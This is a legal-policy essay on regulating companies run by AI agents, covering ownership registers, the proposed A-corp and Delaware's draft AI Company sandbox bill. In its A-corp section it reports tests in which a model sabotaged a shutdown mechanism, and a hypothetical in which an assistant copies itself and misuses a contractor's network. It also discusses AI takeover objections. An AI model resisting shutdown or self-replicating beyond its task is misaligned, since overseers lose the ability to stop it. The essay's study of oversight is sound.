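*The Rights Monster* proposes three requirements for the AI systems themselves: human control, registration and decisions that a court can read. Hoel and Aguirre intend the last two to stop anyone from using an AI system as a shield against liability.

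The proposal responds partly to Delaware's draft bill. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would inherit all of the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel worries about who gets to use those rights, even though the software would not hold them, just as P's program does not hold A's.

Courts might not let such a company keep every right. Bayern and colleagues describe three positions a court could take. It could give the company the same constitutional rights as any other, protect its property but deny it political speech, or give it no constitutional rights, on the theory that companies have them only because human beings act through them. If a court accepted that theory, a figurehead like Nina might help the company, because its lawyers could point to a human on the board.

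How much the requirement of human control would add depends on what "control" means. Companies A and B would fail under any definition, so it would be a real change in the United States. Stowe Storage is a harder case because Nina, its only director, could tell the web host to switch the program off at any time. If the power to intervene is enough, the company passes. If Nina must make the decisions herself, it fails, and the rule would also forbid much of what Luna does at Andon Market, where software chooses the stock, apparently without much harm to anyone.

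Registration would help an injured customer find a responsible person. The register would have to list each deployment of a model, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same one and an entry for the model alone would lead only to its developer. If a program copied itself to another server, the copy would not be on the register unless somebody added it, and the people it is most important to identify are the least likely to do so.

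Readable records of decisions would do the most to expose figureheads. If Stowe Storage's records showed that the program had sent Nina 2,300 decisions in a year and that she had approved them all, typically in four seconds each, a liquidator would have very strong evidence that she had stopped exercising judgment. The records would be less reliable as evidence of why the program had acted, because an AI system's written explanation may not match the process that produced its decision. They would also be of little use until someone had a reason to go to court.

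Together, the three requirements would make it easier to prove that a human had handed over control, but they wouldn't give Nina much more reason to keep it. The Swiss approach to unlawful delegation would give a stronger reason. A statute could reserve certain decisions for a human director, such as borrowing, making large payments, forming another company and changing the software's instructions. A director who let the program make one of those decisions alone would be liable for the result as if the director had made the decision. Andon Labs already works in roughly this way, since its staff approve large purchases, so the rule need not burden honest businesses much.

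The director would also need enough money or insurance to cover any liability, or the company would hire someone with no assets. Limiting how many boards one person may join would make figureheads scarcer. Ireland generally allows 25 directorships and India 20, while Britain sets no limit.

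## Ownership registers and identity checks

Officials can enforce a limit on how many boards one person may join only if they can tell when the same person sits on more than one. A company run by a program files the same papers and sends the same invoices as one run by a person, so to enforce a ban on companies controlled by software, officials would also have to find out who or what controls each company. LoPucki complained that American governments can't do this.

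### What a state learns about a new LLC

To form an LLC in Delaware, a founder supplies the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Wyoming requires about the same. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that many states' LLC statutes do not require anyone to disclose the owners. Someone has to sign the form, but the signer may work for a filing service and have never met the owner.

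Delaware also makes each LLC give its registered agent the name of a human contact. The contact can be an employee with no say in the business. (Delaware's draft bill for software-run companies has its own rules on registered agents.)

LoPucki writes that most state governments "sell anonymous entities" and calls the assurance of anonymity perfect. That is fair for the state's own files, since a state cannot hand over a name it never collected. But the agent, the bank and the tax authorities may each have some information about who is behind the company, and an investigator can subpoena them.

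### The Corporate Transparency Act

In January 2021, Congress tried to fill the gap by passing the Corporate Transparency Act. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control them, to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The duty began on January 1, 2024 (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). It covered most corporations and LLCs formed in the United States, and foreign companies registered to do business there. The Act had 23 exemptions, mostly for businesses that regulators already supervised, such as banks, and for large companies with staff and an office in the country. The reports were kept in a database for law enforcement that was not public.

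A beneficial owner was an individual who either owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. FinCEN defined the second group broadly to include senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. The control test matters more for software-run companies because it does not depend on ownership. If P had given away every share but still adjusted the program each month, P would probably have met it.

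If these rules still applied to American companies when P formed company A on March 1, 2027, A would have thirty days, until March 31, to file a report naming P. After P withdrew on April 1, A would have another thirty days to file an update, but there would be no human left to name. FinCEN's guidance did not cover this case, because FinCEN expected every company to have at least one individual in substantial control. If the program filed nothing, the database would still list P. That entry would be out of date but useful, since P is the person an investigator would most want to question.

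In fact A would not have to report at all. On March 26, 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final version on August 11, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their owners and controllers, but only the foreign ones. FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons.

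The Treasury argues that the rule removes a burden from millions of law-abiding owners. Harbor Cart LLC, for example, would have had to report Rosa and Tom and file again whenever one of them moved house, with little apparent benefit to the public. But the rule also exempts dishonest companies, which a register cannot identify in advance. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and that FinCEN will finish deleting the records by February 2027.

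Twenty-one attorneys general sued in the federal court in Oregon on October 27, 2026. They ask the court to strike down both the interim and the final rule, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt further kinds of company, and much of the case concerns whether it can use that power to exempt nearly all of them. The states also argue that FinCEN failed to consult other departments properly and that federal law requires it to keep the records. Delaware's attorney general joined the suit, although Delaware could collect owners' names itself when it forms a company. No ruling is known as of early December. If the states win after FinCEN deletes the records, companies would presumably have to report again.

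New York has the only state database of this kind, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, and it has shrunk along with the federal one. New York's LLC Transparency Act took its main definitions, including its tests of ownership and control, from the federal law (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when FinCEN narrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, it narrowed New York's too. The legislature passed a bill in June 2025 to separate the state's definitions from the federal ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. In her veto message, quoted in Campolo, Middleton & McCormick's *New York LLC Transparency Act*, she objected that the bill would "create a mandate for businesses in New York" that federal law did not impose.

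New York's law took effect on January 1, 2026, but only for LLCs formed abroad and authorised to do business in the state. Those already authorised have until January 1, 2027 to file, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York’s Limited Liability Company Transparency Act* (2025). Reinvent Albany, which campaigned for the bill, says in *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) that only 0.04 percent of LLCs in the United States are foreign.

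### Identity checks in Britain

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Its company registrar, Companies House, has required directors and "people with significant control" to verify their identity since November 18, 2025. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), such a person may hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, be able to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way. One example is a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major financial decisions.

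People verify their identity through the government's online sign-in service or through an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Nobody can form a new company until its directors have verified their identity, and its controllers then have 14 days to verify theirs. Existing companies had a year to comply.

At the end of that year, about 90 percent of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that on November 11, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements and 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement. That leaves about half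 a percent in neither group, which is at least 25,000 companies because the register has more than five million.

The 12 million verified appointments belong to far fewer people, because many people hold several posts. In its plan for the reforms, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), Companies House expected a little over 7 million individuals to go through the checks. Verification lets the registrar connect a person's posts, so the nominee director from Sark, with his thousand companies, would be much easier to spot today.

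Enforcement has been mild so far. Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the agency's first convictions, on September 16. Jill White was fined £166 after signing accounts and taking part in board decisions for about nine months past her deadline. Modinat Banjo, who ran a clothing company, was fined £80. Marc Dillon received the largest fine, £307. He had verified his own identity but had let White, his fellow director, continue without verifying hers. These directors were late, and nobody accused them of hiding their identities, so the fines are weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who used a false one. But an £80 fine would hardly deter a business that wanted to avoid the rules. Disqualification, which some directors have already received for failing to verify, is a much more serious threat.

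These checks are a real obstacle to the replication that LoPucki feared. A program can copy itself in seconds, but each copy would need a verified human director to have its own British company. The program could use Nina every time, but the register would then show her name against every company.

The identity check confirms that Nina is who she says she is, but not that she makes any decisions, so Stowe Storage Ltd would pass without anyone lying.

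### The European registers

EU countries already keep registers of beneficial owners, under national laws that differ in detail. A 2024 regulation on money laundering is due to remove most of those differences by setting common definitions from July 10, 2027. It will treat as a beneficial owner anyone who holds 25 percent or more of a company, directly or through other companies, and anyone who controls it by other means. A companion directive lets the authorities that run a register carry out checks, including inspections at a company's offices.

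The European registers are harder for outsiders to use than the British one. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to the general public, finding that the rule interfered too much with owners' privacy. The new directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime. The restriction probably matters less for finding software-run companies than for finding corrupt politicians, since police and tax officials keep their access.

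### Banks as a second gate

A registered company usually still needs a bank account, and banks have to make their own enquiries. American banks must have procedures that let them form a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity. Since 2018, a separate FinCEN rule has also required them to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer and, in every case, one human with significant responsibility for managing it.

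Lenders often go further. Arbel and colleagues describe a bank that checks state records to confirm that an LLC exists, identifies its registered agent and managing members, and contacts them to confirm that the loan applicant has authority. Now that FinCEN has exempted American companies from reporting their owners, bank files are probably the best systematic record of who owns or controls a typical American LLC.

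In some ways a bank can screen companies better than a registrar can. It can turn a customer away without proving anything in court, and it sees the payments, so it might notice that a company makes hundreds of purchases a night and never pays a manager. In Britain, banks must report important discrepancies between what they learn about a company and the company's entry in the register, which helps to correct the register.

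Banks look for money laundering, so they may not suspect a software-run storage broker that pays its bills. They check most thoroughly when an account opens, so they can miss a later change of control. No bank is involved when a program holds bitcoin in its own wallet, although exchanges that convert bitcoin to dollars generally have to check their customers too.

### When no human qualifies

All of these rules define the person they are looking for as an individual, meaning a human being. They differ in what happens when a company has nobody who fits:

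| Rule | Ownership threshold | If no human qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| US Corporate Transparency Act, before March 2025 | 25% or more | No clear provision, because FinCEN expected every company to have someone |
| UK register | More than 25% | The company states that nobody qualifies |
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 25% or more | The company says so, gives reasons and names its senior managers |
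| US bank rule | 25% or more | The company must still name one human manager |
| UK bank rules | More than 25% | The bank checks the senior person who manages the company |

Stowe Storage shows the difference. Its shares belong to companies A and B, which own each other, and P has left. Doing a director's job does not ordinarily make Nina a controller. The company could therefore truthfully state on the British register that it has no controller. Officials would have little reason to investigate, because four friends who each own a quarter of a café would file the same statement.

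The EU regulation would require Stowe Storage to explain why it had no beneficial owner and to give Nina's name. That is more useful to an investigator, who gets an odd explanation and someone to ask about it. Company A could not honestly complete such a filing, because it has no human managers either. An American bank that applied its rule properly would refuse Company A an account for the same reason.

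The absence of a human behind a company is informative only where officials or banks respond by asking more questions. At little expense, registrars could ask every company, at formation and each year afterwards, to name a human who can overrule whatever runs the business. An honest software-run company with no such person would have to leave the answer blank. A founder who gave a false name would commit an offence that prosecutors could prove without explaining to a court how the program works.

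Such a question would not catch a paid stand-in like Nina. All ownership registers also depend heavily on what companies report about themselves, their entries go out of date, and chains of foreign companies are slow to untangle. AI tools have made forged documents and faked video more convincing, so remote identity checks need constant improvement.

### The A-corp

Ownership registers link a company to a human once the company is known, but with AI agents it may be hard to tell which company or agent acted. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other firms' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others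 accepts that it made the decision.

The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which means connecting each AI's actions to a human who can answer for them, from "thick" identity, which means telling AI agents apart so that a penalty lands on the one that misbehaved. It illustrates the problem of thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if the twins are happy whenever either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Deterring AI agents therefore requires knowing which of them share goals.

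The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company for AI to run and humans to own. It would work like this:

1. A human forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A later change of owner takes effect only when somebody records it publicly.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number, and its AI manager receives a secret cryptographic key.
3. The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to look at network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
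4. A national registry holds the matching public keys, so a bank or supplier can check in well under a second that an agent has authority for a particular purchase.
5. The law treats every properly signed action as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot escape by blaming one of its agents.

A-corps address thin identity fairly directly, because a signature can be traced to an A-corp and the A-corp to its owner. The technology is ordinary, since websites already prove their identity to browsers in a similar way. The article is less clear about how public the owner's name would be. It describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans, but also compares them to credit cards, where a shop can see that a card is valid but only legal process reveals the cardholder.

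Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone designing it. An AI agent needs money and computing power to do anything, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives an agent with different goals full access to these resources is likely to lose them. Suppose one copy of an assistant has been told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp, it might let the second research taxi prices but not buy tickets. A-corps whose managers give access to the wrong agents run out of money. Those that survive should therefore behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the threat of damages should influence them.

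The thin part of the proposal is more convincing because it does not depend on how AI systems are motivated. It would also rule out companies A and B, which have no human owner, but only if the law made A-corps compulsory, because P has no reason to choose a form that requires an owner. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use would not be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand. They want the law eventually to require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Businesses that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

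However, an A-corp's human owner may not control it. Someone could own an A-corp for a fee, as Nina directs Stowe Storage for a fee. The article favours limited liability, so the owner would normally risk only their stake in the A-corp. It argues that making owners pay more would not deter harm they could not have prevented. That may be right, but a victim whose losses exceeded the A-corp's assets would learn the owner's name and still go partly unpaid. Compulsory insurance would cover those losses better than a more detailed register would.

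The thick part has a larger weakness, which is that one popular model might run thousands of A-corps. The article's scheme is meant to work whether or not an AI agent cares about its copies, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". If copies spread across many A-corps all wanted the same outcome, confiscating one A-corp's money would barely affect them. The article cites some evidence that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing the last one. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that no other copy existed. Behaviour that changes with a sentence in the prompt is weak evidence of settled goals, but it makes the problem harder to dismiss.

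Arbel and colleagues respond to three other objections. One is that they treat software as if it had feelings. They reply that they only need it to behave as though it pursued goals. That seems fair, since deterring ordinary companies doesn't depend on the companies having feelings either.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop, and that an A-corp would give it the resources to reach that point. The paper argues that those resources would be visible and courts could confiscate them, that an AI which can prosper lawfully has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system. This is a reasonable answer for AIs that courts can still control, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about AIs too powerful for courts to control.

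The last objection is that successful A-corps could gradually take over much of the economy. The article replies that the profits of automation will go to someone anyway, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. It also relies on humans keeping the vote. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose almost any legal rights for AI, would presumably be unconvinced.

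The authors concede in a footnote that an owner might take all the A-corp's profits as dividends and wind it up. That power is a valuable safeguard against a takeover, but it also weakens the AI's reason to look after the A-corp's money. The authors suggest that owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Owners who did so would give up some control in order to strengthen the AI's incentive.

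## Company forms written for software-run businesses

The A-corp is only a proposal, but several legislatures have already created legal forms for organisations that run partly on code, mostly with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in mind. A DAO is a group that keeps its money on a blockchain, where programs called smart contracts count members' votes and release funds. If a DAO has no legal form, a court may treat its members as partners, each liable for all of its debts. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Lido DAO go ahead on that theory.

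### What the DAO statutes allow

| Law | What code may do | Controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 2018 | Carry out an LLC's governance, wholly or partly | The operating agreement must include voting procedures and a plan for security breaches |
| Wyoming DAO LLC, 2021 | Manage the company (since 2022, together with its members) | The code must be updatable, and a year without any action dissolves the company |
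| Tennessee, 2022 | Manage the company | The code must be updatable |
| Marshall Islands, 2022 | Manage the company | Identity checks on major holders of voting rights |
| Utah, in force since 2024 | Carry out members' decisions on a public blockchain | Open-source code, and a human whom the filing names |
| Wyoming nonprofit association, 2024 | Carry out members' decisions | At least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose |

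These laws are mostly written for companies whose human members make the decisions and whose code carries them out, so they do fairly little to control a program that decides for itself. Suppose P had formed company A as a Wyoming DAO. The statute requires the code to be updatable but doesn't require a human to update it, so P could give that power to the program. The inactivity rule dissolves abandoned DAOs, but a storage broker that takes orders every night would never trigger it.

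Requiring a high minimum number of members may not help either. Bayern's LLC had 1,000 scattered members, none of whom could interfere with the software. The requirements in Utah and the Marshall Islands are more useful because they give an investigator somebody to question, although that person may have no power over the code.

Delaware's proposal is different because, as Quinn points out, it would specifically allow an AI agent to manage a company.

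### Getting into Delaware's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some of its rules for approved participants. Delaware News announced in July 2025 that Governor Matt Meyer had signed a resolution to develop one for AI. The state's AI Commission chose corporate governance as the first area to examine, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. In April 2026, Mark Cuban posted on X that some state should let anyone form a company out of an AI agent and a digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox, Spotlight Delaware reports.

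The resulting draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. An AI agent here means software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the Wilmington corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included running a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do it in the real world.

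A committee must admit the owner before a founder can form an AIC. The committee has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission, and six must vote in favour. The Secretary of State chairs the committee, appoints two of its members, and either serves as the Sandbox Administrator, who runs the program from day to day, or names someone else to do it. The Chief Justice's seat is a little awkward because the state's Court of Chancery hears all disputes about an AIC's authorized transactions, and appeals go to the Supreme Court.

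Applicants must describe what they want to test, the risks to customers and bystanders, and how they would wind the test down. They also list the state laws they want the committee to waive. The agency that enforces a law can veto waiving it, and nobody gets immunity from civil damages, criminal law or consumer protection law. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that studied the sandbox, could not say which waivers companies would request. "We'll find out when people apply," he said. The committee normally has thirty days to decide, with a possible extension, which seems short for judging an unfamiliar AI system.

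The draft is inconsistent about who may apply. The chapter on AICs lets an individual own one, but the sandbox chapter limits applications to entities organised under Delaware law, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Rosa could not apply in her own name, though she could form a Delaware LLC and apply through it.

The same definition also restricts who an AIC's customers can be. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. Read literally, the bill would let an AIC sell coffee beans to a café company but not a cup of coffee to a passer-by, and Andon Market as it now operates could not join the sandbox. It's unclear whether the drafters meant this, since an AIC must also tell counterparties where to complain about consumer protection matters. If they did, the restriction is one of the strongest safeguards in the bill.

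### One owner at all times

An AIC has exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member, and dissolves as soon as it has none. Unlike most LLC statutes, the draft has no grace period, and the operating agreement may not change the rule. P therefore could not form an AIC and withdraw. P also could not have two AICs own each other, because an AIC may not be the member of another AIC.

The owner must also appoint a human representative. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the owner must run the business itself and designate a new agent within thirty days. The text clearly allows only the owner to start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although press accounts have suggested that the agent could do this alone. Unlike Company A's program, which could hire a lawyer and sue a customer, an AIC's program would need its owner to sue.

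Before admission, the applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials revoke its permission. This comes closer than anything in the DAO statutes to addressing LoPucki's worry about software that nobody could overrule. But an oath is weak evidence that a shutdown will work. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could require the applicant to demonstrate a shutdown before trading begins.

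The owner's power to end the company is less protected than the state's. By default, an AIC dissolves whenever its owner decides, but the owner could apparently sign that power away in the operating agreement. The draft bill's list of rules that an operating agreement may not vary covers dissolution for lack of an owner and dissolution by a court, but not dissolution by the owner's choice. The bill also gives the owner no express right to overrule a particular decision of the agent, although the owner may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". One sentence guaranteeing the owner's power to stop the agent and dissolve the company would fix both problems.

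The rule that an owner automatically stops being the member when it goes bankrupt is probably too strict. Even a profitable AIC would dissolve if its parent failed, disrupting customers who were not at fault. Allowing a court a short period to find a new owner would reduce the disruption to customers and hardly weaken the control.

### Who owns the owner

The owner may be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft has no rule about who must own or run that LLC. This allows the kind of arrangement that the ban on AICs owning AICs was supposed to prevent.

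Suppose P owns Tern Holdings LLC. The committee admits Tern Holdings, which forms Tern Storage AIC to broker online storage. Tern Holdings then admits Tern Storage AIC as a member, and P withdraws. Each company is now the other's only owner. The ban does not apply, because the AIC is a member of an ordinary LLC, not of another AIC. If P also wrote an operating agreement under which Tern Holdings follows the program, the program controls both the business and the only owner that could switch the program off.

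P would still face some obstacles. An AIC may act only within its public statement of purpose, and the committee might ask why a storage broker needed to buy its own parent. The AIC would also have a human representative and a human point of contact, but P could pay someone like Nina to do both jobs, and neither job comes with any power over Tern Holdings.

P could also simply sell Tern Holdings, which owns the AIC, to a stranger. The AIC's public certificate names its owner, and a new owner has to amend it, but no amendment is needed here because the owner is still Tern Holdings. The committee would have checked P's criminal record but might then spend two years supervising the buyer instead.

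The committee could close most of this gap without new legislation, because it may add its own requirements for applicants. It could require every applicant to name the humans who control it, to report any change within a few days, and to keep at least one human with the power to terminate the agent. The legislature could deal with the circular version by barring an AIC from owning an AIC "directly or indirectly", including through ordinary companies. It should also state that a buyer of the AIC itself needs the committee's approval. The sandbox chapter implies this by defining a participant as the approved applicant that serves as sole member, but the requirement is missing from the rules on transfers.

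### The capital rule

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It has to be a viable business, with enough capital for what it does and enough income to pay its debts on time. It must also pass two numerical tests:

- its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount;
- its cash, or securities that are nearly as good as cash, must at least equal that minimum.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000 and Tern Storage AIC owes $400,000. Its assets must then exceed $500,000, and at least $100,000 of them must be in cash. The AIC starts with $520,000 in assets, including $110,000 in cash. The other rows each show one event that might follow:

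| Event | Assets | Cash | Liabilities | Result | Owner must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $520,000 | $110,000 | $400,000 | Passes | Nothing |
| It pays $15,000 cash for servers | $520,000 | $95,000 | $400,000 | Too little cash | $5,000 |
| A customer's $30,000 debt to it proves worthless | $490,000 | $110,000 | $400,000 | Too few assets | Just over $10,000 |
| A customer wins $250,000 in damages | $520,000 | $110,000 | $650,000 | Too few assets | Just over $230,000 |

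Without the cash test, a company could look rich because it owns equipment that would bring in little in a quick sale. The rule also limits what the owner can take out. In the starting position, the AIC can pay Tern Holdings no more than $10,000, since a larger payment would leave the AIC with less than $100,000 in cash. If Tern Holdings knowingly takes more than the rule allows, it has to return the excess.

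Liabilities include contingent ones, which the AIC will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The draft doesn't explain how to value them. If a customer demands $300,000 and has a ten percent chance of winning, the AIC might count the full $300,000 and need assets above $800,000, or count only $30,000 and need assets above $530,000. Courts in bankruptcy cases usually discount for probability, and the Secretary of State could adopt that method in a regulation.

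The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Under ordinary limited liability, Tern Holdings could let the AIC fail and lose only what it had put in. But the draft requires the owner to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, the requirement means that Tern Holdings must contribute the $230,000 and the customer gets the whole award. However, another section provides that the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

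The two sections are hard to reconcile as written. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to join, so the drafters presumably did not intend an unlimited duty to top up. A court would probably limit the duty, perhaps to shortfalls that existed before the harm. The legislature should settle the question, because the answer determines who pays for any large accident.

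Either way, Tern Holdings must pay, not P. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not require it to stay that way. If Tern Holdings later has no assets, a creditor's right to demand $230,000 from it is worth very little. The committee could make insurance, or a guarantee from someone with money, a condition of admission.

### When the owner loses protection

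People injured by a company often try to hold its owner liable by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent. The draft bars these arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the harmful act. If it was not, the injured person may make them but must still prove them, so the owner is not automatically liable.

Even if the AIC has plenty of capital, its owner is liable in two situations. The first is using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines broadly enough to include conduct that the violator should have known was of a prohibited kind. The second is causing or allowing business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. This gives the owner a reason to watch what the agent does, but also a reason to write a very wide statement of purpose, which the committee should resist.

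Suppose Tern Storage's agent steals a competitor's customer list to advertise storage. This is arguably within the company's purpose, and P and Tern Holdings knew nothing about it. Tern Holdings probably did not "use" the AIC to break the law. The competitor can collect from the AIC's assets, but very likely nothing more unless it shows that the owner was itself careless, for instance by ignoring earlier warnings. Most criticism of the draft is about cases like this.

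Zeberkiewicz defends the shield by comparing the AIC to "any limited liability company". The comparison is mostly fair, since Andon Labs already has limited liability for what Luna does if a company owns the shop. But courts deciding whether to pierce the veil ordinarily treat adequate capital as one factor among several, whereas for an AIC it would defeat some arguments completely. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He has a point about the extra protection, because keeping $100,000 in the bank does not show that an owner's agent is safe.

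### Fifty companies and one model

Another weakness of per-company capital requirements is that an owner can divide a business among many companies. In a November 2026 paper, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such requirements become ineffective because AI entities cost almost nothing to create (reported in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose a firm has fifty delivery robots and $5 million, and one of the robots hits a pedestrian, who wins $2 million in court. If a single company runs the whole fleet, it can pay in full. If fifty AICs run one robot each, with $100,000 apiece, the total capital is still $5 million and every AIC meets the minimum, but the pedestrian can collect only $100,000. Grouping the robots in fives would raise that to $500,000, leaving three quarters of the award unpaid. Zucca therefore finds that even entities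 with a few units each keep most of the liability shield.

This would be difficult inside the sandbox. Every innovation needs its own application, every AIC pays $1,000 a year in tax, and the committee could refuse repeated requests from the same people. But the draft doesn't cap the number of AICs one person may control, so the protection depends on the committee paying attention. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into ordinary law if the test goes well. Zucca's objection would then apply in full unless the legislature kept some form of admission.

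Zucca next argues that if all fifty AICs use the same AI model, a single bad update could make every robot cause $300,000 of damage on the same afternoon. The victims would have claims of $15 million against companies with $5 million between them. Insurance normally works by pooling risks that are unlikely to happen together, but these losses would all happen at once.

The model's developer could have prevented the defect, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of such losses under current law. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Financial rules make that lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk so that it has some reason to check the loans. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that its customers can't pay, or the full harm its defects cause if nobody can observe how careful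 it has been.

Delaware's draft has no rule about developers, so injured people have only whatever claims product liability law already gives them. This is a large omission because the developer is often the party best able to make the agent safer.

Raising the minimum capital would not fully solve the problem. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years, or all but one in two hundred. If a shared failure is expected only once in four hundred years, a developer that makes it ten times rarer must still hold the same capital, so the rule gives it no incentive to reduce the risk. Zucca would instead add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

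The committee could imitate the first of these remedies by requiring a guarantee from the parent of any group of AICs, but only legislators could impose the rest.

### Proving what the software knew

A plaintiff in a fraud case ordinarily has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false. A company run by software might reply that its manager doesn't know anything. The draft deals with this by presuming that the AIC knows every fact its agent has, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible human being would have foreseen.

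Suppose Tern Storage's agent keeps selling "backed-up" storage after its log records that the backups have failed. A customer who loses files would not have to prove what the agent understood. The rule on facts that an agent "can derive" goes considerably further, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that it has never actually derived. The AIC can presumably rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't explain how. The presumption covers only the agent and the AIC, so it makes only the company, not its owner, easier to sue.

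The agent must also document each of its actions in a signed record. The owner must keep the business's records for at least two years after the test ends. But if a dissolved AIC publishes a notice to unknown claimants, some of them have three years to sue. A customer who sues in the third year might find that the records no longer exist. The committee could presumably fix this by requiring owners to keep the records for longer.

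Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the state does not endorse it, that the owner has a liability shield, when the test will end, and how to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving these warnings agrees to bring any dispute in the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. The warnings are useful, but they do not have to list the laws that the committee has waived, and they do not help a pedestrian or anyone else who never chose to deal with the company.

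Serving legal papers on an AIC should be fairly easy. Its registered agent must represent more than fifty companies that are not AICs, so P could not set up an agent just for Tern Storage. The agent must also keep an office in Delaware with a human generally present during business hours, and must forward papers to both the AIC and the owner's human representative.

The public would learn much less. Quinn emphasises that the draft exempts many records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The exemption covers what participants submit to regulators, including their periodic reports. Anyone can see an AIC's certificate, which names its owner and describes its purpose, but if the owner is Tern Holdings LLC, the certificate does not identify P. Journalists and researchers would be unable to check how well the committee was doing its job, though criminal investigations could still proceed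 because officials may share the records with other agencies and with grand juries. The committee could, and ideally would, publish anonymised accounts of accidents in its interim reports.

### Ending a test

The Administrator can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved without first going to court. The Administrator can do this if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is breaking the law or is about to, or if the participant's activities fall outside its approved application or are harmful to Delaware or its residents. This lets the Administrator act much faster than a regulator normally could against an LLC, which is valuable because software can do a lot of damage within hours.

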